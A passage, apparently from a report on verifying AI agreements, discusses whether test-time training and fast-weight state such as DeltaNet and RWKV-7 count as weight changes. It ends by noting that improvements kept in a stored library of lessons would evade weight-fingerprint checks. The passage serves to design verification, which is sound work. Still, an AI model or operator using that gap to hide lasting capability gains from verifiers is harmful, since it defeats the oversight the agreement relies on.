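This is a gradient step that teaches *S* to return the value *v* when given the key *k*. Tandon and colleagues explain that a simple form of test-time training is identical to DeltaNet, an existing model design that works this way. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* places RWKV-7, the design that Sarkar and colleagues trained with evolution strategies, in the same family. Engineers can describe *S* as either memory or fast weights, so a ban on all weight changes could forbid ordinary use of these models if the agreement treated *S* as weights.

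The overlap is less serious if the rule concerns what remains after a request. *S* normally starts afresh with each new text, and the slow parameters never change, so a fingerprint taken afterwards would still match. The published tests of test-time training for long texts used fairly small models, with up to 3 billion weights for Tandon and colleagues and 14 billion for Feng and colleagues. They measured how well the models handled long texts, not whether they gained lasting skills. To keep an improvement, an operator has to store it. If the operator stores it as weights, the verifier can look for those weights, but a library of lessons can persist for years without changing any fingerprint of the model.
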